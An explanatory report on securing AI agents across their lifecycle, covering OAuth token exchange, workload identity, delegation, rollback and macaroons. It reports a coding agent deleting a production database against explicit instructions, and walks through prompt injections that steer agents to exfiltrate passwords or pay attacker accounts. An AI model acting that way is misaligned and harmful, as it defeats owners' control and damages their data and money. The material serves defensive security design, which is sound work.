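# Securing AI agents from creation to retirement: signed delegation, controlled change and rollback

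## How AI agents are created, given authority, changed and retired

An AI agent is a large language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and code that let it act in other computer systems. For example, an agent with access to a bank's interface can send a payment order, whereas a chatbot can only draft one. An effect is a change that an agent causes outside itself, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. Somebody has to decide which effects an agent may cause, on whose behalf and until when, and that decision has to remain in force while the agent hands work to other agents, receives updates, runs in several copies and recovers from crashes. Most of the tools for doing this are decades old, and they are harder to apply to agents because an agent may be rather different a few months after it receives permission.

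### What an agent consists of

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the model and its "harness" as one subject. The harness is everything around the model: instructions, planning loop, memory, tools, skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), and the interfaces for handing work to other agents. Someone who tracks only the model will miss changes to the parts that choose and carry out the agent's actions.

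An agent's behaviour can change even if no one edits its code. The agent writes notes into its memory and reads them back weeks later. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent, authorised to diagnose a failing test, that stores an untrusted tool's output as a general rule and then follows it. The company hosting the model can replace it with a newer one. An outside service can start forwarding data to a third party while its name and inputs stay the same. Even without such changes, the same model can give different outputs on the same input, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*.

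A mutation is any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools, memory, code or sub-agents after approval. Behavioural drift is a change over time in what the agent does in comparable situations. A mutation does not always cause drift, and an agent can drift even when its owner has noticed no mutation.

### Creation: which agent is this?

Suppose a company sets up a purchasing agent that reads supplier invoices, compares them with orders and pays them, up to 100 units of currency in total. The company is the principal, meaning a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and be held to account for its use. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined the principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system.

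Before the agent pays anyone, the company registers it so that its systems can tell the agent from every other program. It is less clear what the register should contain. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority delegated to it. Thousands of running processes can share one configuration, and proving which process is calling doesn't establish what it will do next. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

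Registration relies mainly on two cryptographic tools. One is a hash, a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file. Changing one comma in the agent's instructions produces a completely different fingerprint, and for the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The company can therefore record the hash of the instructions it approved and later compare it with the hash of the instructions in use. Equal hashes show that the files are the same, but they don't show whether the instructions are any good.

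A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, they compute a signature from it and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature was made from that document with the matching private key. If someone alters the document afterwards, the check fails. When the company signs the hash of the agent's files, an outsider such as its bank can confirm that the company approved exactly those files.

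### Authority: what may it do, and until when?

The company now issues a grant, which is its decision to let the agent do certain things within stated limits. In this case, the agent may pay approved suppliers up to 100 units in total over the next six months. To prove this to the bank, the agent presents a token, a digitally protected record of what it may do and until when. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers.

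In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the human owner signs a certificate containing the agent's public key, its permitted activities, the largest transaction it may make on its own, a hash of the full policy, and creation and expiry times. A verifier checks that the signature is the owner's, that the certificate has not expired and that the claimed activities fall within the policy. The expiry time limits the damage from a stolen token, just as expiry dates on passwords did in the systems that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

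The purchasing agent's spending limit is harder to include in a token. A token can set a maximum for each payment, but enforcing a maximum total requires somebody other than the agent to track what it has already spent.

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. If a malicious tool finds the purchasing agent's bearer token in a log file, the tool can spend the company's money until the token expires. To prevent this, a token can be tied to a public key. The bank then accepts the token only with a fresh signature proving that the caller holds the matching private key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, uses a related binding for the signed credentials that describe an agent's tools and skills. Each credential names a single agent, so another agent cannot pass off a copy as its own.

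This kind of binding protects against theft. It doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own key, and it fails if someone copies the key along with the agent.

### Delegation: does the sub-agent hold too much?

When the purchasing agent passes invoice checking to a sub-agent, it creates a delegation chain, the sequence of grants from the company through the purchasing agent to the checker. No link should hold more authority than the one before it, and narrowing authority as it passes down the chain is called attenuation. Least privilege, one of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder, determines how far to narrow it. Under this principle, every program should run with only the privileges its job requires. The checker needs to read invoices and orders but doesn't need to make payments.

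With agents, though, the job does not determine which privileges are needed, because the agent chooses how to do the job. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other fetches a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the task could be done with fewer. An administrator who trims permissions only after the agent has picked its plan can miss the larger reduction that a different plan would allow.

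The outside service also lies across a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass from one party's control to another's. Permission on one side does not carry over to the other, so each crossing needs its own authorization. For example, permission to read an invoice does not let an agent send it to a stranger.

Agents can together exceed the authority a user granted, even when every delegation is perfectly attenuated. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each limited to one item. Both obey their limits, but the user ends up with two items.

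### Work: whose wishes is the agent carrying out?

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads in the course of its work. For example, an invoice might include a line stating that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the reader should pay the new account at once. A person might telephone the supplier to check, but a language model may comply, because it receives both its instructions and its data as text.

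*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) outlines a worse scenario. A developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud passwords, send its contents to an outsider and delete the project's history. The agent has all the developer's privileges, so each step runs as an ordinary action, and the logs show a series of tool calls that look legitimate.

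Security engineers knew the pattern long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates other programs) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

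Every check worked as designed. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to specify which it was using for a given file. The engineers first added a command to switch between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which both identifies an object and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler. According to the chapter *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966. In their design, each process had a list of capabilities, and each entry named an object and the permitted kinds of access. A process could create a subordinate process with an empty list and could copy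 into that list only capabilities from its own, a restriction now called attenuation.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) classes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The comparison is good up to a point, but Hardy's compiler had fixed code, so its programmers could decide in advance which capability to use for each purpose. A language model makes that choice as it runs, based partly on text the attacker wrote. Capabilities would stop the purchasing agent from paying an account for which it holds none, but not from paying the wrong approved supplier.

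Writers on agents therefore emphasize another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation. Applied to agents, it requires every protected effect to pass a check that the agent can neither avoid nor alter. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when errors in an agent's authority most easily occur.

### Updates and copies: does the old grant still apply?

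After a month, the company gives the purchasing agent a newer model and a tool for looking up suppliers online. The bank still holds a valid grant for "the purchasing agent". It cannot tell from the token whether that grant should cover the new version, because an ordinary token contains no information about the agent's parts.

When business grows, the company runs two copies of the agent. Zhu and Wang (2026) use this case in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* to show why checking agents one at a time fails. An agent that may spend at most 100 units produces two successors. Each passes inspection and receives the original grant, so together they can spend 200.

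Zhu and Wang treat each installed version as a separate generation, even when two generations have identical files and therefore identical hashes, and they divide the remaining budget among the successors. Replacing a version also needs care, because if the company activates the new version before disabling the old one, a crash between the two steps leaves both able to pay.

### Faults: what does a restore bring back?

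People use "rollback" for two different operations. One is version rollback, which replaces an agent's current version with an earlier one. If the updated purchasing agent starts approving odd invoices, the company reinstalls last month's model, instructions and tools. Cloud providers support this directly. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* describes a system in which each update creates a new version that contains the complete configuration, including the model, and cannot be altered. Memory accumulates separately as the agent works, so it needs its own history. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves versions of an agent's whole memory and can restore an earlier one.

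Checkpoint rollback returns a running agent to an earlier saved point in its work so that it can recover from crashes and mistakes. It does not undo actions the agent has already taken in the outside world. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) illustrates this with an invoice payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph saves a checkpoint after the payment is approved but before it is sent. The agent then pays the invoice. If recovery restarts from that checkpoint, the payment still looks pending, and the agent pays again under the same approval.

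Conventional programs guard against duplicate bank transactions by sending the same reference number on every attempt, so the bank can recognise a repeat. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guard is weak for AI agents because, after a restore, the language model writes the request again and may generate a new reference number, which the bank treats as a new transaction.

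Suppose the purchasing agent had paid 60 of its 100 units before the crash. If the only record of spending was in the agent's own saved state, the restored record shows 100 units left, and a second payment of 60 brings total spending to 120. If the bank or the company keeps the count elsewhere, the second payment fails.

### Retirement: is its authority really gone?

When a company retires an agent, it must delete the program and also revoke any tokens that may still be valid, which means withdrawing their authority before they expire. Zhu and Wang point out that a sub-agent that is offline at that moment can come back later with a stored copy of its grant. Zhou and Zhang add that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that no revocation can recall information someone has already received. Choosing when to cut off access can also be difficult.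 Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that letting a user finish with a sensitive file may be unacceptable, while cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the user's work.

### Four views and four disputes

Proposals for tying authority to an agent take four broad approaches. The first has central issuers register every agent and issue its tokens, building on standards such as OAuth, which already lets people authorise one web service to act for them at another. The second lets any holder of a token narrow its permissions and pass it on without going back to the issuer. The third is stricter and cancels an agent's credentials whenever its components change. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), for example, access depends on a hash of the agent's manifest, which lists its components. The fourth, proposed by Zhang and Zhang, lets the agent keep changing but sets an effect ceiling,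 the largest set of effects that a grant can ever allow, which is fixed when the user issues the grant.

The camps disagree on four questions. Is a valid token enough to allow an action, or must the service also check what has happened since the token was issued? Is it enough for an agent's authority to expire after a short time, or must the principal be able to revoke it immediately? Does rolling an agent back make it safe, given that the effects of its past actions remain? Can monitoring show that an agent is still the one its principal approved after it has changed?

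## The case for central issuers of agent identities and tokens

Many identity engineers think that agents don't need a new kind of identity system. Organisations could issue identities and tokens to agents as they already do to staff and software, if they took more care over it than most do now. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people instead falling into habits that security staff have spent decades trying to stop among human users. They lend agents their own passwords. They hand out API keys, fixed strings that open a service to anyone who sends them, and leave the keys in configuration files and logs. They also run agents under their own accounts on their own laptops, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent deleted a file.

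NIST would give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tie them to the person or system that operates it. A central issuer is the server that does this. It keeps the register of agents, checks who is asking for a token, decides what the token should cover and signs it. Services hold the issuer's public key, so they can check a token from an agent they have never dealt with.

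A central issuer lets somebody other than the agent set the agent's limits, in a place where the organisation can find and change them. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent deleted another company's production database against explicit instructions. A model processes instructions as text and may not follow them, but the database would have refused the command if the agent's credentials had not covered deletion. Large companies also already have most of the infrastructure. Their issuers hold up-to-date records of who works in each department and who has left, and their internal services can check tokens.

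### Registering an agent and proving which program is calling

The register entry for the purchasing agent might record the accounts manager responsible for it, its purpose (paying approved suppliers), its model and version, its tools, and whether it may create sub-agents. The issuer can then refuse requests that conflict with the entry, such as one for a token that opens personnel files, which falls outside the agent's purpose. If an unknown program requests a token as the agent's sub-agent, the issuer can check whether the agent may create any.

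Nobody has settled which fields the entry should have. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper open for comment from February to April, NIST asked which metadata an agent's identity needs and whether it should be fixed or set for each task. The answer probably differs by field, since an agent's owner may stay the same for years while its list of tools can change in an afternoon. An entry that lists a model the agent no longer uses may be worse than one that lists no model, because people will rely on the outdated information.

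The entry can also be vague about what it describes. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Engineers there discussed the difference between the identity of a piece of software and the identity of one running copy of it, a distinction that OAuth's client identifiers have tended to blur. If the company runs two purchasing agents under one identifier, its bank cannot tell which of them made a payment.

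A registered agent must still prove, each time it starts, that it is the program in the register. Workload identity lets it do this without a stored password, which the company would have to protect and anyone could use if it leaked. A workload is a running piece of software, and it receives an identity based on where and how it is running. The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone).

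With SPIFFE, the operator first lists the properties the purchasing agent must have, such as running on certain machines, under a certain system account, or from a software package with a certain hash. A small trusted program on each machine proves the machine's identity to the identity server, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from this local program without presenting a secret. The local program uses the operating system to identify the calling process and checks its properties against the operator's list. If they match, the agent gets a signed credential containing its identifier. In SPIRE, the most widely used implementation, certificates last an hour by default, and the local program replaces them before they expire.

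This approach handles the leaked password well but is weaker at establishing which agent is calling. Two copies of the purchasing agent that start from the same package under the same account match the same entry and normally get the same identifier. The hash covers the files in the package, which may include the agent's instructions, but not the notes the agent has since written into its memory or a model that runs on another company's servers. An agent can therefore hold a valid SPIFFE identity while behaving very differently from the agent the company registered.

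### Acting for a user through token exchange

The bank can tell from an identity which program is calling, but it also needs to know on whose behalf the program is acting. Most proposals use OAuth for this. In OAuth, a user approves access at an authorization server (the issuer, in the sense used here), which then gives the requesting application a token for the service. OAuth is already common among agents. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, requires OAuth 2.1 (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*).

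Basic OAuth has a user and one application. Agents add further links, and the IETF standard for those is RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from 2020. Suppose that Maria, the accounts manager, has signed in and asked the purchasing agent to deal with this week's invoices. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The purchasing agent holds a token that represents Maria, which the standard calls the subject token. It also holds a credential of its own, the actor token, which it may have obtained through SPIFFE.
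2. It sends both to the issuer, along with the name of the service it wants to call and the scope it wants.
3. The issuer checks that both are genuine and still valid, and that this agent may act for Maria. It then decides how much of the requested scope to allow.
4. It signs a new token and returns it. If the scope differs from the one that the agent requested, the reply has to include the actual scope.

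The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-issuer",
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices:read invoices:approve",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796429100
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" (audience) identifies the one service that should accept the token. The two long numbers are the issue and expiry times, five minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970.

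When the purchasing agent hands the checking to a sub-agent, the sub-agent goes to the issuer with this token and its own credential. It gets back a token in which Maria is still the subject, the checker is the actor, and the purchasing agent sits one level further in:

```
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "invoices:read"
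```

An issuer can also leave out the "act" field, which RFC 8693 calls impersonation. The service then receives a token that identifies only Maria, treats the agent as Maria, and logs that Maria approved the invoice. Impersonation lets old services that don't support "act" keep working, but it defeats the purpose of giving agents identities. Ibrahim and Li's first requirement is that agents should not impersonate users.

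Impersonation is hard to eliminate when the company doesn't control the agent. A shop cannot easily tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password. NIST concedes that consumer uses are the harder case, and that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, is still at an early stage in its work on giving agents credentials linked to their users. NIST's advice here is as much about convenience as cryptography, since people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

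### Finer permissions and keys that a thief would also need

A scope such as "payments:create" is crude. It doesn't distinguish a payment of 10 from a payment of 10,000. RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, lets an application ask for permission with a structured description instead of a word or two. The purchasing agent could ask for this:

```
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "actions": ["create"],
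  "supplier": "S-114",
  "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "60.00" }
}
```

The issuer can show Maria the supplier and the amount before she agrees, and the bank can check the payment order against the same fields. Someone has to define "supplier_payment" and its fields, and both the issuer and the bank have to understand that definition.

Finer requests also mean that Maria has to answer more questions. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals flood someone's phone with login prompts until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. A user whose agent asks about every invoice may start approving requests for the same reason. NIST mentions one alternative, an approved "flight plan", in which the user agrees to a set of actions in advance. Structured requests would suit this well, because a person can check a plan that lists suppliers and amounts.

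RFC 9449 deals with stolen tokens through Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), one way to tie a token to a key. The agent makes a key pair, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the agent sends a signed statement containing the request type, the destination address, the time, a single-use number and a hash of the token. The service checks that the signature is valid, that the key matches the fingerprint, and that the statement belongs to this request and this token.

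The statement covers the address of the request but not its contents. An attacker who controls a relay that handles the request after decryption can therefore change the amount of a payment, and the DPoP check will still succeed. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, since that situation is much rarer than ordinary theft of tokens from files and logs. A company that sends large payments through other people's relays would want the agent to sign the payment order as well.

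*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) combines parts of this kind into a design with three tokens for agents that deal with outside services. The first is the ordinary identity token that a user gets on signing in through OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer built on OAuth. The second describes the agent. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and states what this agent may do for this user and for how long. An outside service can then check the user, the agent and the link between them.

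South and colleagues also propose that users state limits in ordinary language, which software then turns into access rules that people can inspect. They prefer limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open, to lists of permitted tasks. This makes sense because the folders can be listed in advance, while nobody can predict every step an agent may come up with. The translation can introduce mistakes, though. If Maria writes "the usual suppliers", the software has to decide which suppliers she means. Laws and colleagues describe proposals for authorised delegation as still largely theoretical, without an implementation or measurements.

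### SAGA: a provider that introduces agents to each other

SAGA has been implemented, and its code is public. Syros and colleagues presented it in *SAGA: A Security Architecture for Governing AI Agentic Systems* at the NDSS 2026 security conference. It governs which agents may talk to each other, using a central server, the Provider, that keeps a register and controls access. The description and figures below come from Laws and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SAGA.

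Suppose the purchasing agent wants to question a supplier's billing agent about an invoice. The supplier's manager has already registered as a user, and the Provider has used an outside identity service to check that the account belongs to a real person. The manager then registered the billing agent, signed a card with the agent's identifier and contact details, and deposited the card with the Provider, along with a stock of one-time keys and a contact policy. The policy lists patterns that a calling agent's identifier may match, each with a budget for how many contacts it allows.

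The purchasing agent asks the Provider for an introduction. The Provider checks the purchasing agent's identifier against the billing agent's policy, checks a counter to see that the budget isn't used up, and checks that a one-time key is left. If all three checks pass, it sends the signed contact details with one key and raises the counter by one. The two agents use the key to agree on a fresh shared secret, from which they derive an access control token that the billing agent will accept only from the purchasing agent. The agents then talk directly until the token expires or reaches its maximum number of requests. After that, the purchasing agent has to go back to the Provider and pass the policy check again.

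The supplier thus decides how many requests a token allows between visits to the Provider. A limit of 500 instead of five means fewer visits, but the Provider then applies the policy less often. The contact policy doesn't cover what the agents say to each other or what the billing agent does as a result. An approved customer's agent will therefore pass every check even if it has been compromised by a prompt injection.

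Laws and colleagues measured the delay between an agent in Europe and one in Asia, with the Provider's controller on the east coast of the United States and its database on the west coast. A contact through plain SAGA took 0.32 seconds. The language models' work took much longer: 8.3 seconds for agents using GPT-5.4-mini to schedule a meeting, 18.6 for agents using GPT-5.4 to submit an expense report, and 34.3 for agents using a Qwen3 model to co-write a blog post. Contacting a central server is not a serious burden for agents that work at this speed.

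### What a compromised provider can do

SAGA assumes an honest Provider. Laws and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked what an attacker could do after taking over part of the Provider. They divided it into three parts, which handle the protocols, decide on access and store the data. They carried out 16 attacks: seven through the protocol component, two through the access component and seven through the database.

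Four of the attacks let agents make contact that the policy forbids, for example when a corrupted database issues extra one-time keys. Five block contact that the policy allows. One skips the check that a new user is a real person, so agents can enter the system with nobody accountable for them. In another type of attack, the Provider discards a user's request to revoke an agent, but the user still receives a confirmation. The owner then believes the rogue agent is gone and has no reason to check again. Even blocked registrations can be hard to repair, because SAGA allows each human one account and a corrupted entry may keep the real person out after the operator has restored a clean server.

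Laws and colleagues built several repairs. The most thorough replaces ordinary copies of the database and controller with copies that have to agree on every change even if some of them lie. Engineers call this Byzantine fault tolerance. To survive one crashed server, a system needs three copies; to survive one lying server, it needs four, and the copies have to exchange many more messages. As long as no more than the planned number of copies turn bad, this stops all the attacks on integrity and availability. The costs are as follows, with throughput measured on the most common kind of request:

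| Version of SAGA | Time per contact | Throughput compared with plain SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.32 s | 100% |
| With monitoring by the cloud operator | 0.33 to 0.34 s | about 95% |
| With auditing by users | 0.33 to 0.34 s | about 85% |
| Hybrid, one database section in ten fully protected | 0.63 s on average | not given |
| Fully protected | 2.45 s | about 1% |

The delay in the last row is bearable. If scheduling a meeting takes a single contact, full protection lengthens the job from about 9.2 seconds to 11.4. The loss of throughput is much more serious, because a provider would need something like a hundred times the capacity to serve the same agents. The hybrid version therefore keeps full protection for the agents that can do the most damage, and relies on cheaper methods for the others. (The tests protected only the database in this way, since it accounts for most of the cost.)

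Auditing is one of the cheaper methods. Users send the Provider requests to which they already know the right answer. They revoke an agent of their own and try to reach it, or register two agents that may not talk and see whether the Provider introduces them. If the Provider corrupts a share α of requests, each check catches a corruption with probability q, and an auditor makes m checks every δ seconds, then the expected time to detection is

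δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

In the experiment, the auditor made three effective checks every 15 seconds against a Provider that corrupted 30% of requests, and every check on a corrupted request detected the corruption. With these values, the formula gives about 23 seconds. For a Provider that corrupts only 1% of requests, the formula gives a little over eight minutes.

These figures depend on the attacker treating all users alike, as in the experiment by Laws and colleagues. A real intruder would more likely have a specific target. Laws and colleagues assume that the Provider cannot tell an auditor from an ordinary user, but even then, if the Provider cheats only one supplier, every other user's audits will come out clean.

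Monitoring doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every request. The cloud operator records what goes into and out of the Provider, reads the database directly, and checks that each database change matches a genuine request and each reply matches the database. With a tenth of a second allowed for changes still in transit, the monitor caught every attack in the experiments, which did not include attacks on the identity check for new users. Users must now trust the cloud operator and its records instead of the Provider. That may be an improvement, since hiding an attack takes two dishonest parties, but it helps little if one intruder controls both.

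None of the repairs stops a compromised Provider from copying the private data it holds, which includes email addresses, login details and a record of which agents contact which. Flanagan worries about this sort of record even when nobody has broken in. She gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Anyone who can link the agent's requests to each other and to the person can learn all of that. More precise permission requests make tokens safer, but they also give the issuer more information.

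Losing control of an ordinary OAuth issuer is in some ways more dangerous than losing control of SAGA's Provider. In SAGA the owner signs the agent's contact details, so the Provider cannot change them unnoticed. An OAuth issuer signs the tokens itself, so anyone who has its private key can create a token for any user and any agent. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge tokens for human accounts and get into the mailboxes of 22 organisations, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board. Supporters of central issuers can fairly answer that guarding one key well is easier than guarding thousands, but if that key is stolen, everyone who relies on it is exposed.

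### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The official work mostly combines what already exists. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST used these responses in its August post and finished its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026) in September. In October it published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate existing standards on agents, so it is not a finished American standard for agent identity.

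The main IETF document is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It describes a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) and defines no new protocol. AIMS treats agents as workloads that should get their identities and tokens the way other workloads do. *Assembly Required*, published by IDPro, an association of identity professionals, describes how the draft came about. People kept proposing token formats for agent identity that they had invented from scratch, and the people behind AIMS concluded: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap."

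According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by a company that sells certificate services, the draft's March version rejects fixed API keys as a way to identify agents and requires each agent to have exactly one workload identifier, which may be a SPIFFE one. The IETF's working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted the draft by September. Adoption makes it the group's own project, but it is still a draft. It also builds on the group's architecture, identifier and credential specifications, which the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments* page still listed as drafts in June 2026.

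Other engineers want to add to the existing standards. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, distinguishes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. Flanagan also separates who an agent is from what it is trying to accomplish, and within what constraints. The older standards address identity much better than purpose, which may be why new proposals keep arriving.

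The claim that the parts already exist also needs some qualification. In its reply to a NIST request for information, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that people expect fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". A company may have an issuer that nominally supports token exchange and internal services that ignore the "act" field, in which case most of the work is getting the parts to function together.

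### Does token exchange narrow authority or only record it?

Critics correctly object that token exchange, as defined in RFC 8693, records the delegation chain but doesn't limit it. The issuer chooses the scope of the new token, and the standard doesn't require it to be narrower than the old one. The nested "act" fields, which identify earlier actors, don't limit the chain either. A service that follows the standard bases its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. So when the invoice checker presents its token, the invoice service can log that the purchasing agent came before it, but should not refuse the request for that reason.

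The reply is that the issuer can do the narrowing. At each exchange it has the old token in front of it, along with the sub-agent's register entry and the request. It can set the new scope to whatever all three have in common:

new scope = old scope ∩ scope registered for the sub-agent ∩ requested scope.

The result can never be larger than the old scope. If the issuer applies this rule at every exchange, the last agent in a chain of any length holds no more permissions than the first. That is how the checker in the example above got permission to read invoices but not to approve them. NIST also points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in progress for carrying the details of an authorization through a chain of calls, which should help ensure that authority shrinks as it passes along.

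The rule is sound, but an issuer can apply it only if it can tell which of two scopes is smaller. This is easy when scopes come from a fixed list of words, but with the structured requests of RFC 9396 it depends on what the fields mean. For example, permission to pay any supplier up to 60 euros is neither wider nor narrower than permission to pay one supplier up to 500. Somebody must write comparison rules for each type of request, and a mistake in those rules can widen an agent's authority without anyone noticing.

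The exchange also works only if the agents use it. A purchasing agent can skip it and give the checker its own token, which the checker can use unless the issuer has tied the token to a key. Even if the token is tied to a key, the purchasing agent can forward the checker's requests under its own name. The invoice service then receives requests from an agent with permission to approve invoices, and the checker's narrower token is never used. No token format prevents this forwarding, so the company has to control which programs can reach the purchasing agent and what it will relay for them.

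Ibrahim and Li instead argue that when a coding agent passes a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, OAuth needs several nested tokens, and the contents of each stay fixed once the issuer has signed it. The first claim seems overstated, because RFC 8693 fits the whole chain into one token, though each link requires an exchange. The second is fair, because if Maria withdraws an order a minute after the exchange, the agent's token still covers it for four more minutes. Ibrahim and Li would store delegations in a live database of relationships and attach conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", which the system evaluates at each request. Control is still central, because the service consults the centre at every request, whereas OAuth consults it at every exchange.

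A central issuer can check the total authority an agent delegates, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. In the earlier example, a user wanted one item and ended up with two because the agent delegated to two buyers with a limit of one item each. Both buyers would have come to the same issuer for their tokens, so the issuer could have refused the second or split the allowance. When an agent narrows its own tokens, nobody checks the total. However, RFC 8693 doesn't require the issuer to keep a record of what it has already issued, and Surapani and colleagues, after reviewing 89 sources, list limits on combined authority among the main remaining gaps. They also report that few documented deployments reliably keep an agent's actions traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Issuers can therefore narrow authority at every step, but there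 is little evidence that most of them do.

Chains that cross company borders are harder still, because the supplier's issuer has no access to the purchasing company's register and must either trust the other issuer's judgement or ask for a new approval. Every link also requires contact with an issuer. At SAGA's 0.32 seconds per introduction, the four introductions in a chain of five agents take about 1.3 seconds, which is little compared with the time the models take. Outages are a bigger problem. An agent that wants to split a job among fifty helpers needs fifty exchanges, and it can make none of them while the issuer is down, so its operator will be tempted to let all fifty share one broad token. Macaroons and AIP remove the reason to do this by letting the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer.

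## The case for tokens that every holder can narrow

An agent that needs fifty helpers could make a narrower token for each one itself. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for one program to give another limited access to a service. The first program can relay the other's requests, which puts it in the path of every request. It can ask the service for a new, more limited token, which requires a request to a server for every helper, as in OAuth token exchange. Or it can make the limited token from its own, which involves no server until somebody uses the new token.

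Supporters of this last method think that authority should shrink as it passes from agent to agent, and that nobody should have to trust a server or the agents in the middle to keep it from growing. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) states the general rule that an agent may do only what every grant in its chain allows, minus anything that has expired. A careful central issuer applies the same rule at each exchange. An attacker who takes over an agent at the end of the chain gets no permission that the agents above it lacked.

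### Macaroons: limits that holders can add but not remove

A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats, and a service accepts a request only if it meets every caveat. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard keyed hash that computes a short value from a key and a message. Someone without the key cannot compute the value for a new message or recover the key from the value.

Suppose the bank issues the company a macaroon for its account. The bank keeps a secret root key K, picks a random identifier id, and computes the first signature:

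s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

The company receives id and s₀. It adds the caveat c₁, "amount ≤ 100", by using s₀ as the key for the next hash:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

It gives the purchasing agent id, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀. The purchasing agent does the same with c₂, "amount ≤ 20":

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Its helper gets id, both caveats and s₂. The helper can add a third caveat because s₂ is the key for the next hash. To remove c₂ or change the 20 to 50, it would need s₁, which it never received and cannot recover from s₂. When a payment order arrives, the bank starts from K, recomputes the chain through the listed caveats, and compares the last value with the one in the token. It then tests each caveat against the order.

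This takes very little computation. On the server that Birgisson and colleagues used, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds. Signing with RSA, then the usual public-key method, took 458 microseconds, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000.

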